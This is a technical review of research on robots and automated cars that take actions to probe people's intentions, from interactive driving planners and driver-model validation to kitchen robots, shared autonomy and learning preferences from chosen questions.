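The probing controller in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, from February 2026, limits risk in another way. It simulates many possible futures and rejects a plan if the average outcome across its worst few futures is too bad. It succeeded in 96% of 500 merges and 94% of 500 intersection crossings. A planner with risk limits but no probing succeeded in 87% and 84%, and the 2023 planner of Wang, Lyu and Dolan, which probes without regard to risk, succeeded in 82% and 78%. A third planner, which combined probing with multiple predictions of what the driver might do, succeeded in 92% and 88%.

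The simulated drivers followed a published model of how two people negotiate a merge, which is more realistic than a formula invented for the test. However, the researchers adapted the model to fit the planner's belief structure and made it deterministic, so the same situation always produced the same reaction. Real drivers' reactions vary, which is much of the reason a single reaction is hard to interpret.

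The controller failed in dense, fast traffic, where it had little room for a meaningful probe and where a mistake about the other driver matters most. Its probes sometimes failed to identify an aggressive driver, and it then committed to an unsafe path and crashed.

The February and November tests used the same ranges of speed, but the two simulations used different drivers, and the February controller merged in 2.0 seconds on average while the November one took 6.0. Comparisons of success rates therefore mean little unless they are made within one simulator.

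### How much probing itself adds

Planners from different research groups differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of probing. Qi, Aori and colleagues (2025), in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving*, built up a planner for merging from a ramp one ability at a time and ran each version 600 times. The version that planned for the worst case merged ahead of the other car in 1.0% of runs. Considering several possible futures in which the other car did not react raised this to 4.6%, and including reactions raised it to 24.6%. Adding a belief about the driver's type and an incentive to probe raised it to 43.0% using a scenario tree and 47.3% using a bonus. No version had a collision.

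Half of the simulated drivers never yielded, so a planner that went first only when the other driver gave way could reach at most 50%, and the probing planners came close to that. However, the version that allowed for reactions treated both types as equally likely whatever the driver did, so the last rise combines the benefit of probing with the benefit of watching. The bonus was also cruder than information gain, since it rewarded the robot car for being close to the other car while the driver's type was in doubt. The bonus produced the most merges, but the scenario tree had the lower total cost, 69 against 81, and braked and accelerated less.

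In these tests, the planner's model of the driver exactly matched the simulated driver. When the robot car came near, a cautious driver aimed for a speed slightly below the robot's and an aggressive one for a speed slightly above it, with some random variation. The planner used the same formula with the same two types, so it only had to find out which type the driver was, and it could do this reliably by driving closer.

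Qi and colleagues also trained a neural network to choose between three of the planners from moment to moment. It used the probing planner in only 1.4% of steps and still merged ahead in 44.8% of runs, while average computing time fell from 1.15 seconds to 0.31. If probing helps at all, most of the benefit may come from a few brief moments.

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), including several of the same researchers, extended the method to busier roads in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving*. They simulated a three-lane highway with 8 to 20 other cars, of which the planner considered up to five at a time. In one episode, the robot car drifts towards the next lane, and the driver there speeds up to close the gap. The robot waits until that car has passed, then changes lanes. In a simulated roundabout, it drives another lap if a driver won't let it reach its exit. The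 simulated drivers again follow the planner's own formula and are of the same two types. Zhu and colleagues report example episodes and computing times but no success rates, so their work shows that a planner can probe among several cars, but not how much probing helps.

### Drivers the planner was not built for

*Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* (Dai, Bae and Isele, 2023) tested its planner on drivers who did not fit the planner's model. The model classified drivers by how many steps ahead they reason about others. A level-1 driver assumes that other people do not think strategically, and a level-2 driver assumes that other people are at level 1. The planner searched a tree of possible moves, with a bonus for reducing the entropy of its belief about these levels.

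Dai and colleagues first tested the robot's belief about a driver's level on drivers who actually had one. With one driver, the robot assigned more than 50% probability to the correct level in 85% to 87.5% of runs with the bonus, and in about 81% without it. Guessing would give 50%, so most of the improvement over guessing came from passive estimation.

They then tested lane changes in which the robot had to leave its lane before it reached a stopped vehicle. The next lane had one, two or six cars, and they did 50 runs with each number. The drivers of these cars followed a standard car-following formula and had no level. In half of the runs, these drivers yielded when the robot came close.

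| Planner | Collisions in 150 runs | Failures to merge in time | Average time to merge (1, 2 and 6 cars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With information bonus | 7 | 4 | 5.5, 7.5 and 10.2 s |
| Same planner without bonus | 15 | 11 | 7.0, 9.0 and 12.6 s |
| Cautious planner with learned predictions | 3 | 8 | 20.1, 24.7 and 31.5 s |

The bonus cut total failures from 26 to 11, more than chance would easily explain. This is better evidence for probing than a higher success rate among perfectly matched drivers. The cautious planner also failed 11 times, but with fewer crashes, so whether the probing planner was better depends on how many seconds of delay are acceptable to avoid a collision.

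Dai and colleagues suggest that the bonus helped by making the estimate of the driver's level more accurate. That can't be the whole explanation, because these drivers had no level to estimate. The bonus may have helped by favouring actions that drivers would notice. For example, the robot could move half a metre towards the next lane, and a driver who yields to a nearby car will respond to that whatever the robot is trying to learn.

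### Learning how altruistic a driver is

In *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving*, Geary, Gouk and Ramamoorthy (2022, first released in 2021) gave each driver an altruism number $\alpha$ from 0 (cares only about their own reward) to 1 (cares only about the robot's). The robot gets a reward of 3 for merging ahead if the driver gives way and −10 if the driver doesn't. It gets 1 for merging behind. For a nudge, it gets 2 if the driver gives way and −1 otherwise.

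With the rewards Geary and colleagues chose for the driver, anyone with $\alpha$ above 0.28 gives way to a real merge, because refusing would harm the robot a lot. Refusing a nudge does the robot little harm, so only drivers with $\alpha$ above 0.5 give way to a nudge. A driver with $\alpha$ between 0.28 and 0.5 therefore fails the nudge test even though they would have let the robot merge.

Three versions of the planner were each tested on one selfish driver, with $\alpha=0.2$, and one altruistic driver, with $\alpha=0.9$. Without a bonus, the robot merged behind both. With an entropy bonus, it nudged, and the altruistic driver slowed down to make room, but the robot still merged behind because the bonus had shrunk before it was sure enough to risk losing 10. With a bonus for observations that would change its expected reward, the robot merged ahead of the altruistic driver.

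Geary and colleagues present this as more thorough exploration, but the robot's behaviour with the selfish driver is worrying. After the driver refused the nudge, the robot tried to merge ahead to find out whether $\alpha$ was between 0.28 and 0.5. If it then considered every $\alpha$ below 0.5 equally likely, merging ahead had an expected reward of −4.2, compared with 1 for merging behind. The robot took the risk because of the bonus. Each combination was run only once, with payoffs set by hand, and the simulated driver used the same payoff table as the planner.

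### Checking a driver model against real traffic

None of these simulations can show whether real drivers behave like the simulated ones. In *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles* (2022), Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink at TU Delft compared the driver model from a controller by Sadigh and colleagues with recorded traffic. The model predicts that a driver will maximise a reward learned by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In this study, the reward had features for speed, lane position, staying on the road and distance from other cars.

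The data came from drones filming German motorways, so the drivers did not know they were being recorded. Siebinga and colleagues extracted 5,581 single lane changes to the left. They excluded changes to the right because German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, a rule the model doesn't contain. They then fitted a separate reward to each lane change and put the resulting simulated driver in the same situation.

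They first checked whether the simulated driver chose the same manoeuvre as the person (the *tactical* stage), then whether it carried out the manoeuvre similarly, with similar gaps and timing (the *operational* stage). An average error in position would have missed important mistakes, because a path that ends in a crash may be only a metre or so from the one the person took.

Fitting failed for 2,302 of the lane changes. Of the remaining 3,279 simulated drivers, 40.2% changed lanes as the person had. Another 26.7% collided with another vehicle, 18.1% stayed behind the car in front, and 15.0% left the road. Counting the failed fits, the model reproduced only 24% of the original lane changes. Even when the simulated drivers succeeded, they crossed into the next lane with a shorter average time gap to the car in front than the real drivers, 0.85 seconds compared with 1.05.

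The test favoured the model by putting each simulated driver in the exact situation it had learned from, with perfect knowledge of where every other car would go. But the model planned only five video frames, or 0.2 seconds, ahead. A car at the average recorded speed travels about six metres in that time, which is too short a distance for planning to overtake a distant lorry. A longer horizon might have improved the result, but Siebinga and colleagues leave that to later work. Since every person in the sample changed lanes, the test also doesn't measure how often the model would predict a lane change that didn't happen.

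A longer horizon would not necessarily prevent the collisions. Suppose a driver pulls into the left lane close to another car. The model measures danger only by distance, so fitting it to this manoeuvre gives a low weight to avoiding collisions. A simulated driver with that weight still has no reason to enter the left lane, where the other car is close, so it stays in its lane and runs into the vehicle ahead. More data would not help, because the problem is the use of distance to measure danger. Siebinga and colleagues recommend replacing distance with something closer to what drivers respond to, such as the time left before a collision.

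This kind of error could mislead a probing robot. In the 2016 planner, a low weight on avoiding collisions distinguished a distracted driver from an attentive one. A robot using that model could mistake a skilled driver who is comfortable with small gaps for a distracted one.

### When wrong predictions make good plans

A driver model can be useful even if it predicts badly. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways for a robot to learn to drive near a person. In the first, which is *model-free*, the robot learns by trial and error which of its own actions earn reward, without predicting the person. In the other two, which are *model-based*, the robot learns to predict the person and plans accordingly. One of these predicts with a neural network that assumes nothing about people, and the other uses a reward learned by IRL.

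In the simulated task, two trucks block the middle and right lanes ahead, and the robot does best if it moves into the left lane in front of the person, who will slow down for it. When the simulated person fitted the IRL model perfectly, the robot using that model merged in front before it had seen any interaction, because it could expect a person who dislikes collisions to make room. The model-free robot needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did worse.

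The neural network had first learned from a person driving alone, so it predicted that the person would not yield. The robot therefore waited and never saw anyone yield, so collecting more data from its own driving did not help. The network matched the IRL model only when Swamy and colleagues added examples from a robot that already drove ideally, and it then needed about ten times as much data. So a robot can need exploratory actions to learn how people in general respond, as well as to find out which type of person it has met.

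Swamy and colleagues then changed the simulated person so that the IRL model was wrong. One version had blind spots, another planned only one step ahead, and another braked in panic when a car came close behind. The most hostile version wanted to stay in front of the robot. The IRL-based robot did well with nearly all of them, but partly by luck, because two errors cancelled out with the hostile driver. The robot predicted that this driver would slow down more than they really did, so it merged in front. With correct predictions it would have waited, because its planner looked only a short way ahead, and waiting earned less reward in the long run.

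In an earlier version of the experiment, the robot approached from behind to make the person move over. Most of the wrong predictions still had the person leaving the lane, so they led to the right plan. A high success rate in simulation is therefore weak evidence that the driver model is right. The 40% from Delft does not measure how often a controller using that model would fail, and Siebinga and colleagues did not test this.

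### Confident and mistaken

Errors do not always cancel out, and the robot's belief may not reveal them. The robot in the earlier example expects attentive drivers to slow for 90% of nudges and distracted ones for 20%, but it could meet a driver who notices everything and slows for only 40%. If this driver slows for four of ten nudges, a robot that started from even odds becomes 99.8% sure that the driver is distracted, even though the driver slows twice as often as the robot expects of a distracted one. It therefore stops probing, and any safety margin that depends on its uncertainty shrinks.

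One remedy is to lower the robot's confidence in its model when its predictions fail. With the noisily rational model, this means allowing for a $\beta$ of 0, at which a driver is as likely to slow as not. Suppose the robot starts by giving this possibility a probability of 10%, and gives 45% each to the driver being attentive and distracted. After the same ten nudges, it gives a probability of 66% to the driver being distracted and 34% to neither description fitting. After twenty nudges with the same proportion of slowing, the probability that neither fits rises to 55%. The robot then predicts a wider range of reactions and has a reason to leave more room.

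But a merge rarely allows twenty nudges. Lowering confidence also doesn't help if the wrong description predicts the driver's behaviour well until an error matters. For example, a driver determined to keep their place might ignore two nudges and then accelerate as the robot moves in. The robot expects a distracted driver to ignore two nudges as well, so even with the extra possibility, it would be 91% sure that the driver was distracted.

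The robot can also hedge against a mistake its designers foresee. Geary and colleagues' planner assumes that the robot leads and the other driver adapts, but the other driver may assume the reverse. They changed the planner to allow for this whenever $\alpha$ might be below 0.5. Before the change, the robot always tried to merge ahead; afterwards, it nudged first and gave way if the driver seemed selfish. However, the simulated driver in these tests still treated the robot as the leader, so they didn't test the hedge against a driver who assumes the reverse.

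A third approach is to stop relying on the driver model when the cars are close. Qi and colleagues tested a switching controller that does this near the merge point, where it changes to a planner that prepares for the worst the other car could physically do, whatever the driver's type. The controller kept a minimum distance of 3.2 metres, compared with 3.0 for the probing planner, and merged ahead about as often. It has not yet been tested with drivers who don't follow the formula.

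## Experiments with people and physical robots

Researchers have to test a probing car on real people to see whether attentive and distracted drivers differ roughly as the car's model predicts. Sadigh and colleagues tested one in 2016, first with simulated drivers and then with eight people in a driving simulator.

### Eight drivers and a phone game

The researchers used three scenarios. In one, the robot car travels beside the person on a highway and can nudge into the person's lane. In another, it is directly ahead of the person and can brake. In the last, the two cars meet at an intersection and the robot car can inch forward. They compared this car with a passive one, which had a reward for avoiding collisions but no information bonus. The passive car keeps to its lane, drives straight on or waits at the intersection.

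Both cars interpreted people's behaviour with the two reward functions described earlier, one for attentive drivers and one for distracted drivers. With simulated drivers, who followed these functions exactly, the probing car had the more accurate belief in every scenario. The passive car sometimes mistook a distracted driver for an attentive one, or the reverse.

The eight people were a harder test because the model had not generated their behaviour. The six men and two women were aged 21 to 26, and all had a driving licence and at least two years' experience. They used a steering wheel and pedals to drive in a simple two-dimensional simulator. Each person met both cars, once while attentive and once while distracted, and the researchers varied the order. They asked people to watch the road and avoid collisions in the attentive drives, and to play a game on a mobile phone in the distracted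 ones. The researchers therefore knew whether the driver was attentive in each drive, which they could seldom know on a real road.

Throughout each drive, the researchers recorded the car's estimate of the probability that the driver was attentive. It averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. These averages combine the probing car and the passive car, so they don't show how much probing added. When the two cars were compared, the probing car did better, giving a higher probability than the passive car when the driver was attentive and a lower one when the driver was distracted. Sadigh and colleagues plot these differences over time but don't give an average for each car.

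An average confidence of 0.66 is not very high, though it includes the start of each drive, when the car had seen little. With the merging rewards from the earlier example, merging is worthwhile only if the car is more than 75% sure.

The extra accuracy came from the drivers' reactions. When the probing car nudged in or braked, attentive drivers stayed farther from it than distracted drivers did. At the intersection, attentive drivers tended to slow down and let it go. With the passive car, the same attentive and distracted drivers were hard to tell apart. The probing car also changed its behaviour after seeing the reaction. If the driver was distracted, it returned to its own lane, braked less sharply, or stopped at the intersection and even backed up.

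### What eight people can support

In the 2016 paper, the test for a difference between attentive and distracted drivers has an F value of 3,080, which for a comparison of two conditions means that the difference is about 55 times its standard error. Eight people can hardly provide that much precision, so it almost certainly comes from the many moments at which the researchers recorded the car's belief. Those moments are not independent, because the car uses Bayes' rule to update each belief from the one before. If a driver happens to brake early, the car's estimate of the probability that the driver is attentive stays higher for the rest of the drive.

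It is safer to count each driver once. If probing improved the estimate for all eight drivers, a result that uniform would have a 1 in 128 chance of arising by luck. If it improved the estimate for seven, a result at least that lopsided would arise by luck about 7% of the time. Sadigh and colleagues don't report how many of the eight it helped. Their plots and tests make it likely that probing helps with young drivers like these, but the sample is too small to show how much it helps with any confidence.

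A sample of eight drivers is also too small to reveal less common reactions. If one driver in four responds to a nudge by speeding up and closing the gap, a sample of that size would include no such driver one time in ten.

The instructions may also have helped the model. The two reward functions differed only in how much the driver cared about avoiding collisions, and the researchers told the attentive drivers to avoid collisions. A driver who is watching the road but is late for work and expects the other car to give way might fit neither reward function.

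### The journal version and a study of influence

The 2016 study measured whether the car had the right belief, but not whether it drove better as a result. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, the 2018 journal version, added an analysis of how active estimation affects the robot's actual reward, and reports that it improves efficiency. It also tested different starting positions and whether the robot could work out people's intentions in addition to their driving style. Sadigh's thesis includes a version of the intentions test in which the robot car makes room to see whether a simulated neighbour wants to merge. The thesis reports the attention experiment with the same eight drivers and averages, so it does not provide a second sample of people.

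The journal version also included another 2016 experiment, in which the robot car tried to change what people did. The car received a reward for having a particular effect on the driver and none for gaining information. Eight men and two women drove in the same kind of simulator. In the first scenario, the car pulled in front of them to make them slow down. In the second, it occupied two of three lanes to make them move left or right. In the third, it tried to get them to cross an intersection first, which it could do by reversing.

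In all three scenarios, people moved in the intended direction, though not exactly as the simulated driver did. The statistics have the same weakness as before, since the test for speed treats data from ten people as about 160 independent observations. But the effects are large and visible, and they support the assumption behind probing that a planner can predict at least the direction of a person's response.

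They also make the benefit of probing harder to measure. A nudge that slows an attentive driver reveals that the driver is attentive, but it also opens a gap for the robot car to merge into. If the car then merges sooner, the cause may be the information, the gap or both. Researchers could separate these effects by having two cars make the same nudge and letting only one update its belief afterwards.

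### Thirty recipes and a simulated cook

In 2026, Ghose and colleagues tested probing outside of driving. Their robot steers people towards critical decision points, where people with different goals would do different things next. In their kitchen task, a cook has one of 30 recipes in mind and alternates steps with the robot, which has to work out the recipe while helping. The recipes take 18.7 steps on average without mistakes.

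They compared their planner with three others. The first, adapted from the 2016 planner, chooses actions for their information gain. The second, Bayesian Delegation, works out the most likely recipe from what has happened so far and helps with that, without trying to learn more. The third is a version of their planner that ignores the history of the interaction when it judges how revealing a situation is.

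| Planner | Average extra steps, simulated cook | Extra steps making a smoothie, physical robot | Extra steps making a parfait, physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points, with history | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Information gain | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Critical decision points, without history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

The simulated results cover all 30 recipes, with three trials. The full planner typically made its first correct guess in the first third of the interaction. A correct guess can be lucky, so Ghose and colleagues also recorded the last wrong guess, which came around the midpoint. Both came earlier than with any other planner. A robot that did nothing useful would roughly double the length of the task, so with 11 extra steps, most of the robot's turns were wasted.

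The planner without history failed by fetching a glass and a mixing spoon. Each is used in some recipe, but no recipe uses both.

Ghose and colleagues also tested the two parts of their planner's score separately. With only the preference for general actions, the robot identified recipes well but wasted many steps. With only the term for changing its belief, it wasted fewer steps but was poor at identifying the recipe. The full planner did better than either part alone.

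The part of the score that measures information did little for accuracy by itself, which is surprising for a method that is supposed to work by seeking information. Most of the improvement seems to come from the robot taking the general steps and leaving the revealing ones to the cook. If so, the planner based on information gain might also improve if it preferred general actions, but Ghose and colleagues did not test that combination. Their results show that the complete planner works better in this kitchen, but not whether critical decision points are a better measure than entropy.

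The simulated cook was also easy to predict. It always followed a valid sequence for its recipe, and the robot's prediction network had trained on 10,000 valid sequences for each recipe. Someone who forgets the salt or switches to making a stew halfway through would be harder to predict.

### The physical kitchen

The physical version used a robot arm, artificial food, and coloured beads in place of liquids. The appliances turned on but did not heat or cut anything. The cook described each action aloud, so the robot did not have to recognise what the cook was doing.

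One of the researchers played the cook. Each planner helped with two recipes, a kale and tomato smoothie and a parfait with nuts and chocolate, and the cook always began with the same action. In the smoothie run, the robot using the full planner got yoghurt and collected water, which left the cook to add the distinctive ingredients. The robot was certain of the recipe by step 10. In the parfait run, it fetched strawberries and blueberries because it confused the parfait with a similar recipe that includes fruit.

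Ghose and colleagues call these runs proof-of-concept case studies, which is fair. The runs show that the planner can control a real arm among real objects. They are weak evidence about how people behave, because a researcher who knows how the method works may unintentionally choose the next ingredient in a way that helps it.

### Hide-and-seek

In the second task, the person has a reason to conceal their intentions. A robot seeker tries to catch a hider who secretly follows one of six to eight strategies, each leading to different hiding places. Both players are small wheeled robots with a forward-facing camera, so the seeker often can't see the hider.

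Ghose and colleagues' seeker first shows itself, which makes the hider flee towards a place where the possible strategies diverge. The seeker then moves out of sight. The hider, believing itself safe, continues towards its real destination, and the seeker watches which way it heads and goes to intercept it.

In simulation, this seeker caught the hider faster than two other seekers in all four environments. One of them explored at random and updated its belief whenever it saw the hider. The other tried to get as close as possible to the hider whenever the hider was visible. This kept the seeker in plain view, so the hider kept dodging and the seeker learned little about where the hider was trying to go.

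The seekers ranked in the same order in the physical game. Over five trials for each of six strategies, the seeker that used critical decision points needed 27 time steps on average, compared with about 51 for the chasing seeker and about 66 for the random one. A researcher again controlled the hider with a games controller, saw only the map and the hider's camera view, and followed a strategy from the list the robot already had.

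Neither of the other seekers planned its moves to gain information, so the game does not compare critical decision points with the 2016 approach. It does show that a seeker can do better by deliberately creating a revealing situation than by chasing or waiting for luck. This method depends on the hider returning to its original plan after being flushed out. The simulated hider always did, but a person playing to win might well choose a new hiding place.

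### When a person and a robot share the controls

In *shared autonomy*, a person steers a robot, often an arm, while the robot works out what the person wants and helps. Sadigh and colleagues suggested in 2016 that the robot could usefully probe the person's intent by deliberately committing to one possible goal and seeing whether the person went along with it or objected.

*Balanced Information Gathering and Goal-Oriented Actions in Shared Autonomy* (2019) tested a milder form of this. The robot sometimes moved to positions where the person's next input would reveal the most about the goal, and otherwise moved towards the goal it had inferred. Participants had to do another task at the same time. The researchers compared this system with one that only moved towards the inferred goal, and with ordinary remote control. Both assistive systems made the robot's belief about the goal settle sooner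 and let participants finish the task faster than remote control did. Each had advantages over the other, so neither was simply better.

There is also a good case for not probing in this setting. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) uses an approximation much like the QMDP method described earlier. The robot never acts to learn, but it can start helping before it knows the goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), a longer account of the method, gives the example of a feeding robot that doesn't yet know which bite the person wants. The robot turns the fork the right way and moves towards all of the bites. The paper counts it as an advantage that the robot "will not oppose the user to gather information".

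The method works well when information is easy to get. In shared autonomy it usually is, because the person is already moving the joystick towards something. A driver cruising in the next lane reveals much less until somebody disturbs them. This probably explains why probing looks more valuable in the driving experiments than in shared autonomy.

In the 2015 user study, help from a robot that did not probe people's intentions let them finish faster and with less input than a standard method that predicts one goal and blends its own commands with the person's. But their ratings were divided, because some people cared more about keeping control than about speed. A robot that deliberately moved the wrong way to see whether they objected would presumably have annoyed them more.

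A robot can also try to learn more without making a revealing movement itself. A joystick can usually move an arm in only a few directions at a time, so the person has to switch between control modes. In *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020), people can ask the robot to choose the mode in which their next command should reveal most about their goal. Participants strongly approved of the robot's help with steering, but they often asked for a mode and then did not use it. The paper suggests that they may not have understood why the robot had chosen it. When a mode goes unused, the robot learns less than planned, because its choice helps it identify the goal only if the person steers in that mode.

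In online and in-person experiments for *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024), the robot displayed its belief about the person's goal as a percentage in half of the interactions. People gave the robot less input when they could see this percentage, presumably because they had little reason to steer a robot that already appeared to be heading to the right place. The display therefore changes what the robot should infer when a person does nothing. When the display is on, doing nothing may mean that the person agrees, and a robot that learned from people who had no display could fail to infer this.

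### How people take to being probed

Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people accept being probed, and they warned that people might not always react well. Later evidence is thin and mostly indirect. Participants in Chen, Hsu and Lee's driving simulator felt uneasy, and the shared-autonomy ratings show that people can dislike a robot's help even when it saves them time. Ghose and colleagues could not ask people how they felt because they had no outside participants.

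Discomfort can also make the robot's inferences less accurate, by changing the behaviour it is trying to interpret. Sadigh and colleagues warned, for example, that a defensive driver could turn aggressive. The robot in the earlier example expects attentive drivers to slow for most nudges and distracted drivers to slow for few. If an attentive driver slows for the first two nudges, then gets annoyed and ignores the next two, the robot's belief that the driver is attentive rises from 50% to 95% and then falls to 24%. The robot mistakes an irritated driver for a distracted one because it has no category for drivers whose mood it has changed.

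People could also learn to take advantage of the probing. The 2016 car backed away from drivers who did not react, which is right if they are looking at their phones. But an attentive driver who wants to go first at an intersection can also make the car back away by ignoring it. The eight participants had little reason to try this, since they were not competing for anything and had been told to avoid collisions. Commuters who met such cars every morning would have a reason to try it and many chances to practice.

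Researchers would have to follow the same people through many encounters to detect either effect. The 2016 experiment contains a little of this data, because each person met the probing car more than once. Varying the order of the drives helped prevent any learning from favouring one car over the other, but Sadigh and colleagues don't report whether people reacted differently to the later probes.

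## Learning preferences from people's answers to chosen questions

A kitchen robot can find out what a person wants by asking. But people struggle to put a number on how good a movement is, and many can't demonstrate what they want either, because a robot arm with many joints is hard to steer. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a robot show a person two behaviours and ask which one they preferred, a question called a *preference query*.

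### From an answer to a belief

Let $\Phi(A)$ and $\Phi(B)$ be the feature totals of two trajectories, and $w$ the person's reward weights. The robot assumes that the person picks $A$ with probability

$$P(A\mid w)=\frac{\exp\big(w\cdot\Phi(A)\big)}{\exp\big(w\cdot\Phi(A)\big)+\exp\big(w\cdot\Phi(B)\big)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It is the noisily rational model with only two options. For example, if $A$ is better by 2 units, the person picks it 88% of the time. After an answer $q$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief, $b_q(w)\propto b(w)\,P(q\mid w)$.

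Each answer gives at most one bit of information, so a robot needs at least ten answers to single out one of 1,000 equally likely reward functions, and more if the answers are noisy. It has to choose its questions well to keep the number down.

### Removing hypotheses

The 2017 method chooses the question that should eliminate the most hypotheses. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each $w$ by $P(q\mid w)$. Before rescaling, the probabilities then add up to $P(q)=\sum_w b(w)P(q\mid w)$ instead of 1, so the answer has removed $1-P(q)$. The robot gets answer $q$ with probability $P(q)$, which makes the expected removal

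$$\sum_q P(q)\big(1-P(q)\big)=1-P(A)^2-P(B)^2$$

This criterion is called *volume removal*. It reaches its maximum of one half when the robot considers both answers equally likely. Sadigh and colleagues used it to design new pairs of driving manoeuvres. In simulation, their method found the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not design new ones.

However, the formula depends only on the robot's prediction, which can be 50% for two reasons. Half of the hypotheses may firmly predict $A$ and half $B$, or every hypothesis may predict that the person will guess. If the robot shows the same trajectory twice, the person has to guess, so the question gets the maximum score although the answer reveals nothing. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Asking Easy Questions*. Their printed proof averages the squared probabilities, whereas the criterion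 squares the average probabilities. This error would make identical pairs the only best questions. With the correct expression, identical pairs tie for best with every other pair that splits the prediction evenly, so the criticism still holds. Bıyık and colleagues think volume removal worked in practice because the optimiser usually settled on another pair before finding an identical one.

Pairs that are almost identical cause the same problem. In one example, a robot knows only that a person wants it to reach for a plate at a speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. It halves the range by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

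### Questions people can answer

Bıyık and colleagues choose the question with the highest *mutual information* between the answer and the weights. This is the expected information gain of the earlier sections, with an answer in place of a driver's reaction:

$$I=H(b)-\sum_q P(q)\,H(b_q)$$

By Bayes' rule, $b_q(w)/b(w)$ equals $P(q\mid w)/P(q)$. The average logarithm of the left-hand ratio is the fall in uncertainty about the weights. The average logarithm of the right-hand ratio is the fall in uncertainty about the answer that would come from knowing the weights. The two falls must be equal, so

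$$I=H(q)-\sum_w b(w)\,H(q\mid w)$$

The mutual information is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty when answering. Volume removal also rewards the first term but leaves out the second. For two identical trajectories, both terms are one bit, so the mutual information is zero.

Suppose a robot carries a cup, and the two reward features are speed and clearance from the table's edge, each between 0 and 1. The robot believes there is a 60% chance that the person is in a hurry, with weights of 3 for speed and 1 for clearance, and a 40% chance that the person is careful, with weights of 1 and 3. The robot can show a contrasting pair of paths, where $A$ is fast with no clearance (1, 0) and $B$ is slow with full clearance (0, 1), or a similar pair, (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55).

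| | Contrasting pair | Similar pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a hurried person picks A | 88% | 55% |
| Chance that a careful person picks A | 12% | 45% |
| Robot's prediction for A | 58% | 51% |
| Expected volume removed | 0.488 | 0.500 |
| Robot's uncertainty about the answer (bits) | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Person's own uncertainty (bits) | 0.527 | 0.993 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.456 | 0.007 |

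Volume removal picks the similar pair because the person's two possible answers are closer to equally likely. But an answer about that pair would move the robot's belief that the person is in a hurry from 60% to only 65% or 55%. An answer about the contrasting pair would move it to 92% or 17%.

A question can also be too easy. If one path is fast with full clearance and the other is slow with none, both kinds of person pick the first 98% of the time, so the mutual information between the answer and the kind of person is zero.

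Bıyık and colleagues tested both criteria with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people watching a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each criterion in a random order. Participants rated the mutual-information questions easier in all three tasks, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. They had ranked the features beforehand to make their answers more consistent, so people who haven't done this may answer less reliably.

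"Easy" here means easy according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Two paths that differ in six ways can have very different rewards and still take a person a long time to compare. To allow for this, the researchers also tried subtracting a penalty that is smaller when the paths differ mainly in one feature.

By the same subtraction, the robot should stop when no question is expected to gain more than it costs. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal, but their proof only compares stopping with asking a fixed number of further questions. A robot that can decide after each answer may do better. Suppose it is 95% sure that the person is in a hurry, and its best question is the contrasting pair, which costs 0.12 bits. The expected gain is 0.10 bits, so under the rule the robot stops. But there is a 16% chance that the person would pick the slow path, which would lower the robot's confidence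 to 72% and raise the expected gain from asking again to 0.39 bits. If the robot asks once, and asks again only if the person picks the slow path, it gains on average about 0.02 bits more than the questions cost.

### Starting from demonstrations

Preference queries are a slow way to learn everything about a reward. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, combined them with demonstrations, and Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) developed the method further in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. The robot first forms a belief from demonstrations $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_L$,

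$$b_0(w)\propto P(w)\,\exp\Big(\beta_D\,w\cdot\sum_i\Phi(\xi_i)\Big)$$

where $P(w)$ is its belief before any data and $\beta_D$ is how reliably the person demonstrates. It then refines this belief with preference queries. They prove that this order is the most efficient. The robot can aim its questions at whatever the demonstrations left unclear, whereas a demonstration is the same whenever the person gives it. In two studies with a robot arm, people also preferred the combined method.

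The formula leaves out the normalising sum that maximum-entropy IRL uses to compare a demonstration with its alternatives. If every possible path passes close to the table, the robot will conclude from a demonstration that the person likes being close to the table. Measuring each feature relative to its average over the possible paths would remove most of this error.

### Choosing where to request a demonstration

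The robot can also choose the situation in which it requests a demonstration. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), the robot picks a starting position in a grid world, and a simulated expert continues from there. An earlier method picked the start from which the expert's moves were hardest to predict, which has the same flaw as volume removal. The grid includes a "jail" that nobody can leave, where all moves are equally good and the expert moves at random. The earlier method requested a demonstration from the jail every time and learned nothing useful.

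One of the new methods picks the starting point with the highest mutual information between the demonstration and the reward. It learned to act optimally within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs. But a robot that already avoids lava doesn't need to know exactly how bad lava is. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) makes the related criticism that volume removal and information gain both reduce uncertainty about the reward's parameters even when different parameters would lead to the same behaviour.

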